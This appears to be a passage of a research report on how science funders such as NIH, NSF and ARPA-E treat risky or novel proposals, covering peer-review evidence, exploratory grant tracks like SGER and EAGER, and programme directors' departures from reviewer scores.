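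NIH could settle whether the penalty applies to first applications by checking its data on all applications, funded or not. Azoulay proposed this in an essay for Brookings (2023).

The best available substitute is *Do funding agencies select and enable risky research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022). It studied successful and unsuccessful applicants to the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists in all fields. Applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win grants, especially early in their careers. This was true even among those who had written papers in the most cited 1% of their field. This suggests that the penalty extends beyond renewals. But the study assessed applicants' earlier papers rather than their proposals, and it used novelty as a stand-in for risk.

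The difference between novelty and risk matters because Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty helped NIH grants win renewal. Grants whose papers combined subject terms that had first appeared together in the previous three years were more likely to be renewed, and this increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. A funder that measures its risk-taking by counting novel projects could therefore conclude that it takes risks when it is cautious.

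### An experiment with randomly assigned reviewers

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. It offered cash prizes for the best 12 and a later round of seed grants worth $1 million. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought of it.

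Reviewers whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the proposals' quality cannot explain the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more flaws. They also considered whether reviewers were protecting their own work from rivals, which might have made them especially harsh on the very closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also highly novel. They found neither pattern.

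The result on novelty is weaker evidence, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. They used 689 scores of proposals from within the university, where they knew enough about the applicants to adjust for their publications and citations as well as the proposal's topic and format. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel. However, scores rose with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth.

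Differences in how the studies measured novelty may help explain why it helped at NIH. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted combinations that had entered the literature within the past three years, many of which other scientists were presumably pursuing too. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had published. Reviewers may well like a proposal that is up to date and distrust one that has no precedent. The competition Boudreau and colleagues studied also differed from NIH's because the reviewers never met, the proposals were short, and all the reviewers came from one institution.

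### How scientists would weigh disagreement

A panel's average score depends on the funder's rule as well as on the reviewers, so scientists might favour risk more than the averages suggest. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested this in *Choose Your Moments* by asking 313 NIH-funded biomedical scientists to act as the funder. Each participant saw the titles of four projects, based on real grants, with invented scores from 30 reviewers. They ranked the projects by funding priority, then did the same for three more sets. The researchers varied the scores to measure how much weight participants gave to the average and to the disagreement around it.

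The average reviewer score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased the chance that participants would choose a project by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. Participants also preferred projects that divided the reviewers. Raising the variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread, by one standard deviation increased the chance by 1.8 percentage points.

Participants would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance, on a nine-point scale where 9 is best. This is equivalent to ranking projects by their average plus a tenth of their variance. Suppose one project has an average of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3, and another has an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5. The first has the higher average, but under the participants' rule it gets 6.73 and the second gets 7.25, so the more divisive project ranks higher.

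Participants who knew a project's field well favored disagreement among reviewers more than others did, while those furthest from the field gave it almost no weight. This complicates the finding that specialists are harsh. A specialist may mark a proposal down for its flaws but still treat disagreement among reviewers as a sign that the idea is interesting when deciding what to fund.

Carson and colleagues applied the participants' preferences to four sets of scores, including some from earlier experiments with reviewers. Using all participants' preferences changed about 5% of funding decisions, and using the relative experts' preferences changed about 10%. The study does not show that the extra divisive projects would have turned out better. It measured what scientists said they would do with imaginary money, and only about 9% of those invited across its two experiments completed them.

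### Possible causes of the penalty

Averaging is the most mechanical explanation, and it is why the divisive proposal B lost to proposal A in the earlier example. It can penalise risky proposals only if they divide reviewers more than safe ones do. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers’ Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, found that they did. In late 2020 and early 2021, 605 experienced reviewers read mock critiques of an imaginary proposal and scored it. When the critiques mentioned a risk, the scores were worse and more widely spread. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers agreed in giving highly novel proposals lower scores, with no wider spread. Averaging could therefore explain part of a penalty for risk, but a rule favouring proposals that divide reviewers would do little for the most novel ideas. There is little evidence on how switching to such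 a rule would work in practice. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, notes that experiments have barely explored how funders should combine individual reviews into decisions.

Reviewers may also give too much weight to flaws in a proposal's method. An unfamiliar project has more open questions, and a specialist can spot more of them. This could explain why close experts were harsh in the medical school experiment, but the researchers did not record which flaws the reviewers noticed. The mock critiques give more direct support. When the critiques mentioned no special risk, reviewers' overall scores were closely tied to how important and innovative they thought the project was. That connection was weaker when the critiques mentioned a risk, but the overall scores were tied to the ratings of the method in both cases.

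The same experiment gives the clearest evidence on preliminary data. When the critiques complained that the applicant had done no pilot studies, the odds of a worse score were about 22 times higher (plausibly anywhere from 5.5 to 85). A complaint that the applicant had little experience of leading research multiplied the odds by 15, and both complaints together multiplied them by 36. The reviewers were reacting to criticisms that someone else had written, so these figures apply more to panel members who rely on a colleague's critique, as most people who vote on an NIH application do, than to those who read the whole proposal.

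Requiring pilot results hurts early-stage ideas most, because applicants often need a grant to produce those results. It also seems likely to hurt new investigators, who have fewer other projects to borrow time and equipment from.

The evidence that reviewers are cautious by temperament is weaker. Gallo and Schmaling gave their participants a personality test and found that those who were more open to new experiences scored proposals no differently. The scientists in Carson and colleagues' study even preferred projects with some disagreement among reviewers. The budget may matter more than temperament. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects out of ten and then learned that they could fund only three. The project they dropped tended to be more divisive than the ones they kept. When they learned instead that they could fund a fifth, they showed no particular preference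 for a divisive one. If panels behave the same way, NIH's falling success rate will have made them more cautious, and a larger budget might not reverse the change.

Scientists hold back some risky ideas before peer review begins. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private programme that made funding decisions quickly. Of the respondents, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Some would pursue more ambitious programmes or test ideas that others expected to fail. Believing that reviewers reject bold proposals is enough to keep scientists from submitting them, even if the belief is wrong.

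### The case for the reviewers

Low scores may mean that the proposals are weak. Many ideas are unusual because other scientists considered them and saw that they would not work. A scientist who moves into a new field leaves behind much of the expertise that made the earlier work good. Applicants also tend to overrate their own projects, so funders should discount their promises. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that these reasons may justify some penalty, and dispute only its size. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects on average.

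Several results also show no penalty for novelty, or a very small one, which contradicts the claim that reviewers reject anything new. NIH rewarded novelty, and its most disruptive grants did no worse than average ones after the researchers adjusted for papers. At first renewal, the grants that stood out most did about as well as those in the middle, before that adjustment. At the medical school, a moderate amount of novelty raised a proposal's score.

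Boudreau, who led the medical school experiment, concludes in his 2026 survey of 52 published experiments that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. He also concludes that the evidence does not support the common view that peer review is highly ineffective. He expects reviewers to disagree most at the frontier of knowledge, even when peer review works well, because they must judge new ideas by what they already know.

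A funder would have to back some of the rejected proposals to find out whether reviewers are wrong about them. Even if most of those projects failed, as the reviewers expected, a funder looking for rare, large successes might still have been right to back them. In that case, the reviewers would have estimated the odds correctly, but their scores would be a poor way to choose projects for that goal.

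### Proposals drafted with language models

Applicants can also make proposals more conventional without meaning to. In 2026, a team led by Dashun Wang and Yifan Qian published a study of NIH and NSF proposals that showed signs of drafting with large language models. Northwestern's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI assistance were four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding. Their text was also closer to that of recently funded projects. When NIH funded these projects, they produced more papers, but not a larger number of highly cited ones.

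The study could not show why these proposals did better. Qian suggested that reviewers may prefer incremental projects that are easy to carry out, and that a language model helps applicants write proposals that match this preference. The models may also have just made the proposals clearer, or the scientists who used them may have differed in other ways. The measure of distinctiveness is also limited, because a model could make an original idea sound ordinary without changing the planned research.

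If the similarity extends to the ideas, AI assistance is making funded research less varied. Proposals with signs of AI assistance were less distinctive at both agencies, among funded projects as well as submissions. At NSF, however, these signs had no significant connection with winning a grant. A funder's portfolio could therefore narrow even if its reviewers do not favour conventional proposals, because applicants are submitting more of them.

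## How do special tracks for exploratory, high-risk research work?

A funder that thinks its reviewers are too hard on risky ideas can either let some proposals bypass them or change what the reviewers look for. NSF has made small grants without external review since 1990, though its staff have spent far less on them than the rules allowed. NIH and the European Union have mostly kept their reviewers and asked them to reward ambition.

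### Small grants without outside reviewers

In 1987, NSF's engineering directorate began letting programme officers fund some untested ideas on their judgement alone. Two years later, NSF's director, Erich Bloch, asked for an evaluation. A brief assessment concluded that reviewers would have marked these projects down, often because the ideas had not yet been developed or tested enough. A panel of outside experts then advised NSF to offer such grants in every field, and in fiscal year 1990 it launched Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER, pronounced "sugar"). Wagner and Alexander, who led an evaluation of SGER commissioned by NSF, recount this history in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013).

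SGER had no budget of its own. Programme officers paid for exploratory grants from their programme's ordinary money and could spend no more than 5% of its annual budget this way, according to Seiken, in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. Applications were two to five pages long. Seiken gives a ceiling of $50,000 per grant, while Wagner and Alexander, writing after SGER had ended, give $200,000. By the end of fiscal year 2006, NSF had made 4,972 SGER grants for $284 million, an average of less than $60,000 each.

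Most awards began with a researcher describing an idea to an officer, who said whether it was worth an application. In 2005, 76% of SGER applications succeeded, more than three times the rate for proposals that went to reviewers. That rate excludes ideas officers discouraged before anyone applied, so it doesn't show that they were generous. Officers also sometimes suggested a small grant themselves, for the most promising part of a proposal that a panel had rejected or seemed likely to reject.

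SGER also paid for urgent work, such as collecting data after Hurricane Katrina. NSF later split SGER into two grants, EAGER for early-stage ideas and RAPID for urgent research. Wagner and Alexander date the split to 2007, but NSF says it added EAGER to its grant rules in January 2009.

### An EAGER application, step by step

Suppose a computer scientist has an untried method for detecting deception by AI models. Before sending NSF an EAGER proposal, the scientist must send a concept outline that names the researchers and the part of NSF that might be interested, briefly describes the idea, and explains why it suits this type of grant. Applicants send the outline by email or through a web form, according to *Chapter I*, the part of NSF's rulebook that covers the steps before a proposal is submitted.

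A programme officer reads the outline and replies by email, saying whether the scientist may submit a full proposal. The scientist must attach that email to the proposal, or NSF will reject it without review. One officer can therefore end the application, whereas an ordinary proposal needs no such permission.

The full proposal describes the project in at most eight pages, against 15 for an ordinary one, and has to explain why the work does not fit an existing programme. NSF's *Chapter II*, which covers the preparation of proposals, also says that EAGER is not for collecting preliminary data. This is awkward for applicants, because reviewers mark ordinary proposals down severely for lacking such data. Applicants have to present the project as a test that is worth doing for its own sake, even if the results later support a bigger application. In practice, testing an idea and collecting preliminary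 data are hard to separate. Two-thirds of the SGER holders who answered Wagner and Alexander's survey had used their results as the basis for an ordinary proposal, or planned to.

NSF staff then review the proposal themselves. The officer may consult outside experts but must tell the applicant about it. Applicants cannot ask NSF to reconsider a rejection. To continue the work with NSF money after an EAGER grant, a scientist must submit an ordinary proposal for full external review, so EAGER postpones that review until there are some results to judge.

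| Grant | Purpose | Maximum award | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER | Untested ideas that might transform a field | $400,000 | 2 years |
| RAPID | Urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster | $300,000 | 1 year |
| RAISE | Bold projects that span several disciplines | $1 million | 5 years |

All three amounts include the university's overheads, and none of the three grants requires external review. RAISE applicants need the agreement of at least two programme officers, because more than one programme or discipline must provide substantial funding. NSF raised the EAGER ceiling from $300,000 and the RAPID ceiling from $200,000 on 8 December 2025. The online *Chapter II* still shows the old amounts, but the December notice overrides it. In July, NSF (2026) said it aimed to replace the whole rulebook in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October. FASEB (2026) was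 still sending comments on a revised draft in late November.

A higher maximum grant helps with expensive experiments, but it can reduce the number of ideas NSF tries. With $4 million, an officer could make ten EAGER grants at the new maximum or about 70 grants of $57,000, the average size of an SGER grant. If each project had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 40% with ten grants and 97% with 70. This comparison overstates the advantage of small grants, because prices have risen since SGER and some ideas cannot be tested for $57,000. But a funder gains from larger awards only if they improve each project's chances enough to make up for funding fewer projects.

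### Did SGER find transformative research?

Wagner and Alexander's evaluation ran from 2007 to 2009 at SRI International, a non-profit research company. Their team interviewed 20 NSF programme managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grant holders, 80% of whom replied, and analysed publications, citations and patents. They left out grants for urgent work. Before they started, they expected about 10% of projects to have significant results and about 1% to have spectacular ones. They concluded that more than 10% had produced transformative results.

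This figure has become the main argument for small grants without external review, but it is weaker than it looks. The article gives no citation threshold or other fixed test for "transformative", and it does not report how many projects qualified. For the cases it describes, the evaluators picked candidates from grant holders' own answers and programme officers' comments, then checked them against citations and other documents. They favoured grants from before 2002 because the effects had had time to appear. This is a reasonable way to find good examples, but it cannot show what share of projects were transformative.

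Wagner and Alexander are also inconsistent about what the 10% refers to. At one point they describe it as the share of awards that achieved spectacular success by creating whole new fields. Taken literally, that would mean SGER awards created almost 500 scientific fields in 16 years. David, in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, writes that they defined transformative results rigorously, but such a definition is hard to find in their work. David runs a charity that makes small research grants, and cites the figure to argue for more of them.

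Some of these grants had impressive results. In the early 1990s, one researcher used an SGER grant to explore whether DNA could be read by passing it through a nanopore, a tiny hole in a membrane. No refereed paper had yet suggested sequencing DNA this way, and the work needed both chemistry and physics. The programme officer saw that success could greatly reduce the time and cost of sequencing. The resulting paper was widely cited, and a research community grew up around the method. Another grant holder suspected that changes in gene activity in honeybees' brains affected the colony's behaviour. He had no experimental basis for the idea, and he did not submit a full proposal because other scientists considered the honeybee unsuitable for genomics. His work became one of the foundations of a new field, sociogenomics.

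The evaluation lacks a comparison with ordinary grants. Ordinary NSF awards have also led to new fields, and the same search for striking cases might find just as many among them. Wagner and Alexander considered a controlled comparison impossible and instead used a benchmark from a 2007 US National Academies report, which suggested that about 3% of projects would have transformative results. The Academies and the evaluators did not use the same test for what counts as transformative, so the gap between 3% and 10% may reflect only a difference in standards.

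Wagner and Alexander see the high success rate as partly a fault. They argue that a truly high-risk programme should fail more often, so officers must have picked fairly safe projects. That is possible, but officers may also have been good at spotting ideas, or the evaluators may have been generous in calling results transformative. The data cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody estimated each project's chance of success when NSF funded it.

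The survey is limited because it asked grant holders to judge their own success, in some cases many years later, and did not include anyone whom an officer had turned away. It also found that avoiding reviewers was not everyone's main motive. About a quarter of grant holders rated at least one fear about review as extremely important in their decision to seek an SGER grant. They feared that a panel would find the idea too risky, too new to understand, too controversial, or contrary to what the field believed. The others may have cared more about getting a quick decision, or may have needed only a little money.

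Of the exploratory grant holders known to have followed up with an ordinary proposal, 73% had won an award, 18% had been turned down and 9% were still waiting. By comparison, NSF funded fewer than a quarter of the proposals it reviewed in 2005. The comparison overstates the benefit of the exploratory grants, since researchers whose ideas had not worked presumably did not apply. But it does show that many of these ideas could satisfy reviewers once there was some evidence for them, which exploratory grants are meant to provide.

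Many of the transformative cases came from mid-career scientists who were changing direction, such as psychologists who began using virtual reality in their experiments. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH was less likely to renew the grants of scientists who made such moves. Small grants may therefore be most valuable to people with a good record in one field and none in the field they want to enter.

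### Why programme officers hold back

An internal review in 2001 found that SGER took about 0.6% of NSF's operating budget, although the rules allowed 5%. In 2009, NSF's director, Arden Bement, urged officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on EAGER and RAPID, according to David. The two together did not reach 3% even in 2020, when NSF made many RAPID grants for COVID-19 research. The Federation of American Scientists puts their recent share at just over 1% of the money NSF awards. This low spending needs explaining because NSF's leaders kept asking for more, although 5% was always a limit and spending less is not in itself a failure.

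One explanation is that officers feel exposed to criticism without outside reviewers. *Science Funders, High-Risk Research, and Apple Pie* (Good Science Project, 2023) quotes a 2014 report in *Science* that many officers seemed uncomfortable making awards without them. It argues that hardly anyone at a science agency wants to speak against peer review, so an officer may drop the idea as soon as a colleague asks whether people in the field will object.

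The pandemic gives a rough test of this. RAPID grants don't need external review either, and officers used them heavily in 2020, at Congress's urging. They did not make more EAGER grants that year, and in 2021 they made the fewest since the programme became fully established in 2010. Officers will evidently skip external review when an emergency justifies it. But if an EAGER project fails, the officer may have only their own opinion that it was worth trying to justify the grant, and being allowed to skip review does not make that opinion easier to defend.

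Workload probably matters too. The Federation of American Scientists admits that the evidence is anecdotal, but thinks the most plausible explanation is that officers find it hard to give small grants priority. An officer with a budget of $10 million could spend 5% of it on one ordinary grant of $500,000 or on about nine grants of SGER's average size, each with its own conversation, internal review and reports. Wagner and Alexander note that SGER saved staff time on each proposal, but an officer who counts the effort per dollar may still prefer the single large grant. Every exploratory grant also leaves less money for proposals that reviewers have already praised.

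Officers may also spend little on EAGER because they seldom need it. NSF denies that its ordinary review is too conservative, and points out that officers can recommend proposals that were not among a panel's top choices. Many of the staff Wagner and Alexander interviewed also thought NSF already took sensible risks. If officers regularly fund bold projects through the ordinary route, low spending on EAGER does little harm. But they can't fund projects that researchers don't propose, and the honeybee researcher was not going to submit a proposal.

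Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these causes contributes. NSF could learn more by checking how many concept outlines researchers send and how many its officers refuse. If researchers send few, low demand explains the shortage, and publicity might help. If they send many and officers refuse most of them, the cause is the officers or their budgets.

NSF now wants to make more of these grants. MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio* reports that NSF encouraged greater use of them in August 2026, when it opened $1.5 billion of funding for basic research. In September, Stone announced more short grants with applications of only a few pages and quick decisions. David doubts that encouragement will work, since NSF has tried it for years, and proposes managers whose only job would be to give out small grants. Large awards would then not compete for these managers'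 time. If the managers also had their own budget, exploratory grants would no longer reduce the money available for ordinary ones.

### Keeping the reviewers but changing their task

NSF also uses outside experts in an unusual way in its Ideas Labs, workshops where it helps invited researchers develop projects on a difficult problem. Applicants send two pages about themselves, including their experience of teamwork and their willingness to take risks, and a panel advises NSF on whom to invite. A different panel comments on the ideas while participants are still developing them, and at the end writes a joint assessment of each one. Programme officers decide within two weeks which ideas may become full proposals. The panellists cannot receive money from the lab or collaborate on its projects.

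A team in an Ideas Lab can fix a flaw the same day a reviewer points it out, whereas an applicant in an ordinary competition gets a lower score and learns of the flaw months later. But NSF chooses the topic, so the scheme doesn't help a researcher whose odd idea concerns a different problem.

NIH changed its criteria instead. In 2004 it created the Director's Pioneer Award and asked reviewers to put more weight on the scientist's creativity than on a detailed experimental plan. In 2007 it added the New Innovator Award for early-career scientists, which did not require preliminary data. A transformative research grant followed in fiscal year 2009, as Wagner and Alexander note. These awards remove some of the requirements that most disadvantage early-stage ideas, but reviewers still choose the winners.

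NIH commissioned an evaluation of the early Pioneer awards from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the US government. The evaluation found that the winners' work had more impact than that of comparable scientists with ordinary R01 grants. Its comparison group makes it better evidence than exists for SGER, but it cannot show that the different criteria were responsible. Pioneer winners also had more money than a typical R01 provides and more freedom to change their plans, and NIH had picked them for their exceptional promise.

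The European Innovation Council, an EU body that supports new technology, runs a similar track called the Pathfinder. It funds early research towards radically new technologies, usually by teams from several countries, and reviewers must consider whether a project's approach is high-risk and high-gain. The Pathfinder's open competition funded roughly 4% of proposals in 2024 and roughly 2% in 2025, after the number of applications had almost doubled. At these rates, most decisions are between very good proposals, on which reviewers agree least. A proposal may also need enthusiasm from nearly all its reviewers to win, regardless of the criteria on risk.

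Telling reviewers to value risk may not change their choices much. The European Research Council also sought high-risk, high-gain research, yet Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants with a history of risky work were less likely to win its grants. New criteria can stop reviewers from demanding pilot data, but they don't help reviewers judge how likely an untested idea is to work.

### Fewer reviews for ordinary proposals

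NSF's December 2025 rules cut the minimum number of reviews to two and made panel discussion optional. This gives programme officers some of the freedom with ordinary proposals that they have with EAGER grants. Officers previously had to justify in writing any decision to rely on only two reviews. NSF now lists both internal and external review in new calls for proposals, so that staff can choose between them after seeing the proposals.

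NSF made the changes to save time and labour, and did not present them as a way to fund riskier work. *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the foundation had 65% of the staff it had employed a year earlier. Most of those who left had resigned voluntarily under a government scheme. NSF planned to start hiring again and aimed to give 75% of applicants a decision within six months. According to the staff memo, officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without three reviews, and the changes grew out of a survey of NSF employees.

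Using two reviewers instead of three can help or hurt a bold proposal. Suppose that one specialist in three would strongly oppose it, and that one opponent is enough to have it rejected. Its chance of avoiding opponents is 30% with three randomly chosen reviewers and 44% with two. Now suppose instead that only one specialist in three would see its promise, and that the officer needs at least one supporter to fund it. The chance of finding one falls from 70% with three reviewers to 56% with two. The change therefore favours ideas that most experts like and a few detest over ideas that only a few experts understand. With two reviewers, the result also depends more on luck, and if they disagree, no third opinion is available to show which of them is unusual.

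How much split reviewer scores matter depends on how the program officer handles them. NSF's biology directorate uses panels to discuss proposals with variable scores and asks for at least two external reviews, according to FASEB. That seems a sensible use of a panel's time, since discussion can show whether a low score reflects a fatal flaw or a misunderstanding. Other officers could follow the same rules but decline a divisive proposal without discussion because its average score is low.

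According to Briefly's *NSF softens grant-review rules to cope with backlog*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, some programme officers say that internal reviews save time but worry that NSF may not assess good candidates thoroughly enough with fewer outside opinions. The memo adds to this concern because it allows the officer handling a proposal to be its internal reviewer. That officer could choose the one outside reviewer, write the other review and then make the recommendation. A division director still has to approve it, but only one of the reviews would come from outside NSF.

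Applicants will also learn less from a refusal, because NSF now wants most panel summaries to be no longer than five sentences. The summaries should still mention significant differences of opinion, but a researcher with an unusual idea may struggle to tell whether the panel disliked the idea or the way the proposal explained it.

The National Science Board's *Policy Recommendations*, a summary of its report on merit review, gives some support to both sides. It concludes that competition based on expert review is the best way to award funds, but also recommends giving programme officers as much power as possible over both individual decisions and portfolios. The Board wants NSF to recruit reviewers from more industries, institutions and regions. It found that 96% of staff were clear about how to assess a proposal's intellectual merit, but only 53% were clear about how to assess its broader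 impacts, a criterion the Board would like to rename "societal benefits". Officers who rely more on their own judgement will therefore be applying one criterion that nearly half of staff find unclear.

The effects will probably differ between fields. Cobb reports that NSF has trouble finding reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies, and that it plans first to revise its conflict-of-interest rules to make this easier. AI safety research fits both descriptions, so internal reviews, which were meant to be rare under the memo, could become fairly common there. The memo also requires the internal reviewer to have enough expertise, and a depleted staff is less likely to include someone who does.

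## How do programme directors choose projects, and how do their choices differ from reviewers' rankings?

NSF's programme officers rarely use even their limited freedom to fund projects without outside reviewers. At an ARPA-style agency, choosing projects is a large part of a programme director's job. The best evidence on how directors choose comes from the energy agency ARPA-E, where researchers could compare directors' choices with outside experts' scores. Between 2009 and 2015, directors departed from the scores for about half of the projects they funded. Those projects had early results similar to those of the other funded projects, but this does not show that the directors chose better than a ranking would have.

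### The ARPA model

The US Department of Defense set up ARPA, now DARPA, in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. By 2018 DARPA was spending about $3 billion a year on outside research through roughly 100 programme managers, as it calls programme directors. Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007, and the agency began work in 2009. Britain's ARIA is a more recent agency of the same kind.

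Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, identify four features that DARPA and ARPA-E share. Both are flexible organisations, largely independent of the departments above them. Their staff design the programmes, choose the projects, and manage them closely after the award. The researchers suspect, though nobody had tested it, that these features work best together, so a funder that copied only the staff's freedom to choose projects might not get the results it hoped for.

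Directors serve fixed terms, usually of three to five years. ARPA-E could hire them outside the civil service rules, so it could recruit scientists and engineers more quickly and pay them well more easily. Goldstein and Kearney argue that short terms encourage boldness, because directors who cannot stay don't need a record of safe choices.

In the 1960s, DARPA manager Robert Taylor chose a contractor for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He passed over the large defence company Raytheon for a team that included a smaller firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, because he thought it a better "cultural fit", which a review panel would probably not score. DARPA did not have to collect outside reviews, but ARPA-E did collect them, partly because clean energy is more exposed to political attack than defence.

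### From a job interview to a contract

According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a new ARPA-E programme usually began with an idea that a candidate for programme director pitched in a job interview. The procedure may have changed since then. The agency wanted technology that neither companies nor other public funders were developing. Once hired, the director read the literature, visited laboratories and companies, and held workshops to find out which targets experts considered ambitious but possible. One director took it as a good sign if colleagues elsewhere in the Department of Energy responded to an idea with blank stares or said "that will never work".

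The other directors then looked for flaws in the plan, and the head of the agency decided whether to go ahead. This process could take 18 months of a three-year contract, so most directors created only one programme.

Each programme had a technical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric-car batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800–1,200. Applicants know from such a target what counts as success, and the director can later use it to judge their progress. Azoulay and colleagues therefore consider the model suitable for young technologies with measurable goals. They doubt that it suits basic research, or an aim such as understanding the human brain, because nobody can measure how far a project has advanced it.

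Applicants to ARPA-E first sent a concept paper of five to seven pages. Outside experts scored it, giving equal weight to its possible impact and its technical merit. The programme director then listed the applicants to encourage to submit full proposals, discussed the list with a review board that the director usually chaired, and sent it to the head of the agency for a decision. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers and encouraged 19% of them. This saved many researchers from writing full proposals that were unlikely to be funded. Much of the selection therefore happened before the full proposals that Goldstein and Kearney studied.

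ARPA-E's reviewers usually weighted a full proposal's impact, technical merit and team qualifications at 30% each, and its management plan at 10%. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E showed applicants their reviews and let them reply, often in no more than four pages, before it made a decision. A reply could correct a reviewer's mistake without changing the score, so a director sometimes had a good reason, not recorded in the data, to depart from the ranking.

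The review board then recommended projects, and the head of ARPA-E made the final choice. If the programme director had a conflict of interest, another one took over. Successful applicants spent about 90 days negotiating a budget and milestones with the agency, which pressed them to aim higher than they had planned. Some milestones were "go/no-go" points, typically from early in the second year, at which ARPA-E could end the project. But it set aside the whole award at the start, so a team that met its milestones did not have to worry about the agency's next budget.

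### How often directors departed from the ranking

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the review scores of 1,216 full proposals submitted to ARPA-E by the end of 2015. They left out the agency's open calls, in which several directors chose projects together. Reviewers scored proposals on a five-point scale where 5 is best, and each proposal had three reviews on average. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

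ARPA-E's programme directors were more likely to select proposals with higher reviewer scores, but they did not strictly follow the ranking. When a proposal's average score was one point higher, its chance of selection was 19 percentage points higher. The difference would have been 47 percentage points if ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the best averages. Directors' choices were related to the scores for impact and technical merit, but hardly at all to those for qualifications and management.

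The researchers called a selected proposal "promoted" if its average score was below the cutoff for its programme. If a programme had selected nine proposals, for example, the cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. The share was 52% when they ranked proposals by their lowest score and 47% when they used the highest. Only 27% of the projects would have won funding under all three rules. Promoted projects were less common at NIH, at 13% in the mid-2000s.

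The battery programme, for example, selected 9 of 74 proposals, and several of them had average scores well below the top nine. In *Can taste beat peer review?*, Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, points out that the winners cluster closer to the top when the proposals are ranked by their highest score from any one reviewer. The programme's director seems to have cared more about whether at least one reviewer was impressed than about what the others thought.

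The directors were less independent of the reviewers than the 55% figure suggests. If they had ignored the scores, about 69% of the projects would have been promoted, so they did follow the reviewers to some extent. The ranking was also unreliable. Reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a typical standard deviation of 0.74 points, which gives an average of three scores a standard error of about 0.43. Across proposals, these averages had a standard deviation of only 0.69. A rough calculation from these figures, assuming bell curves, suggests that a second set of three reviewers would have put 40–50% of the first set's winners below the cutoff. Programme directors therefore disagreed with the reviewers only somewhat more often than other reviewers would have.

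Directors were also building portfolios of different approaches, so they had a reason to pass over a high-scoring proposal for a lower-scoring one that added variety. The battery programme, for example, supported new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium.

### Disagreement or one enthusiastic reviewer?

Goldstein and Kearney also tested whether directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. Among proposals in the same programme with the same average score, those with more widely spread scores were more likely to be selected. A one-point increase in the standard deviation of a proposal's scores was associated with a 14-point rise in its chance of selection. Advocates of giving directors discretion now cite this result, because reviewers may disagree most about uncertain ideas.

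This result is fragile, however, because the link between disagreement and selection was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. Two scores are a poor measure of how much experts disagree. They also make it impossible to tell whether programme directors prefer disagreement or a high score from at least one reviewer, because a wider gap around the same average always means a higher top score. For example, scores of 4 and 2 have the same average as 3 and 3, but the top score is 4 instead of 3.

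The evidence that directors looked for one high score is stronger. When the analysis included both the highest and the lowest score, only the highest predicted selection. This link was stronger among proposals with at least three reviews. Directors also tended to agree with the middle score, so they were not just choosing proposals that only one reviewer liked. A proposal did best if most reviewers scored it well and one scored it very highly, and a single low score made little difference.

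Some directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They might discount a reviewer who worked in a distant field or always marked harshly. Goldstein and Kearney tested whether any of 15 words in the reviews predicted selection. After they adjusted for the average score, only "creative" clearly did. If one reviewer in three used it, the proposal's chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. But only 2% of reviews contained the word, so this is at most a clue to what directors valued.

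Whether reviewers called a proposal "risky" did not clearly predict its selection, although proposals described this way tended to get higher scores. ARPA-E had told reviewers to look for transformative ideas, so they may have meant the word as praise. This weakens the claim that directors chose risky projects that cautious reviewers had marked down. The study shows that directors chose different projects from those reviewers ranked highest, but the evidence that these were riskier is indirect.

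### Did the promoted projects do worse?

The researchers compared the promoted projects with the rest on three early signs of progress. "Market engagement" covers private investment, further government partnerships, new companies, stock market listings, acquisitions and products. The table shows the difference for projects promoted by average score, adjusted for programme, type of organisation and initial budget. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

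| Result | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| At least one of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

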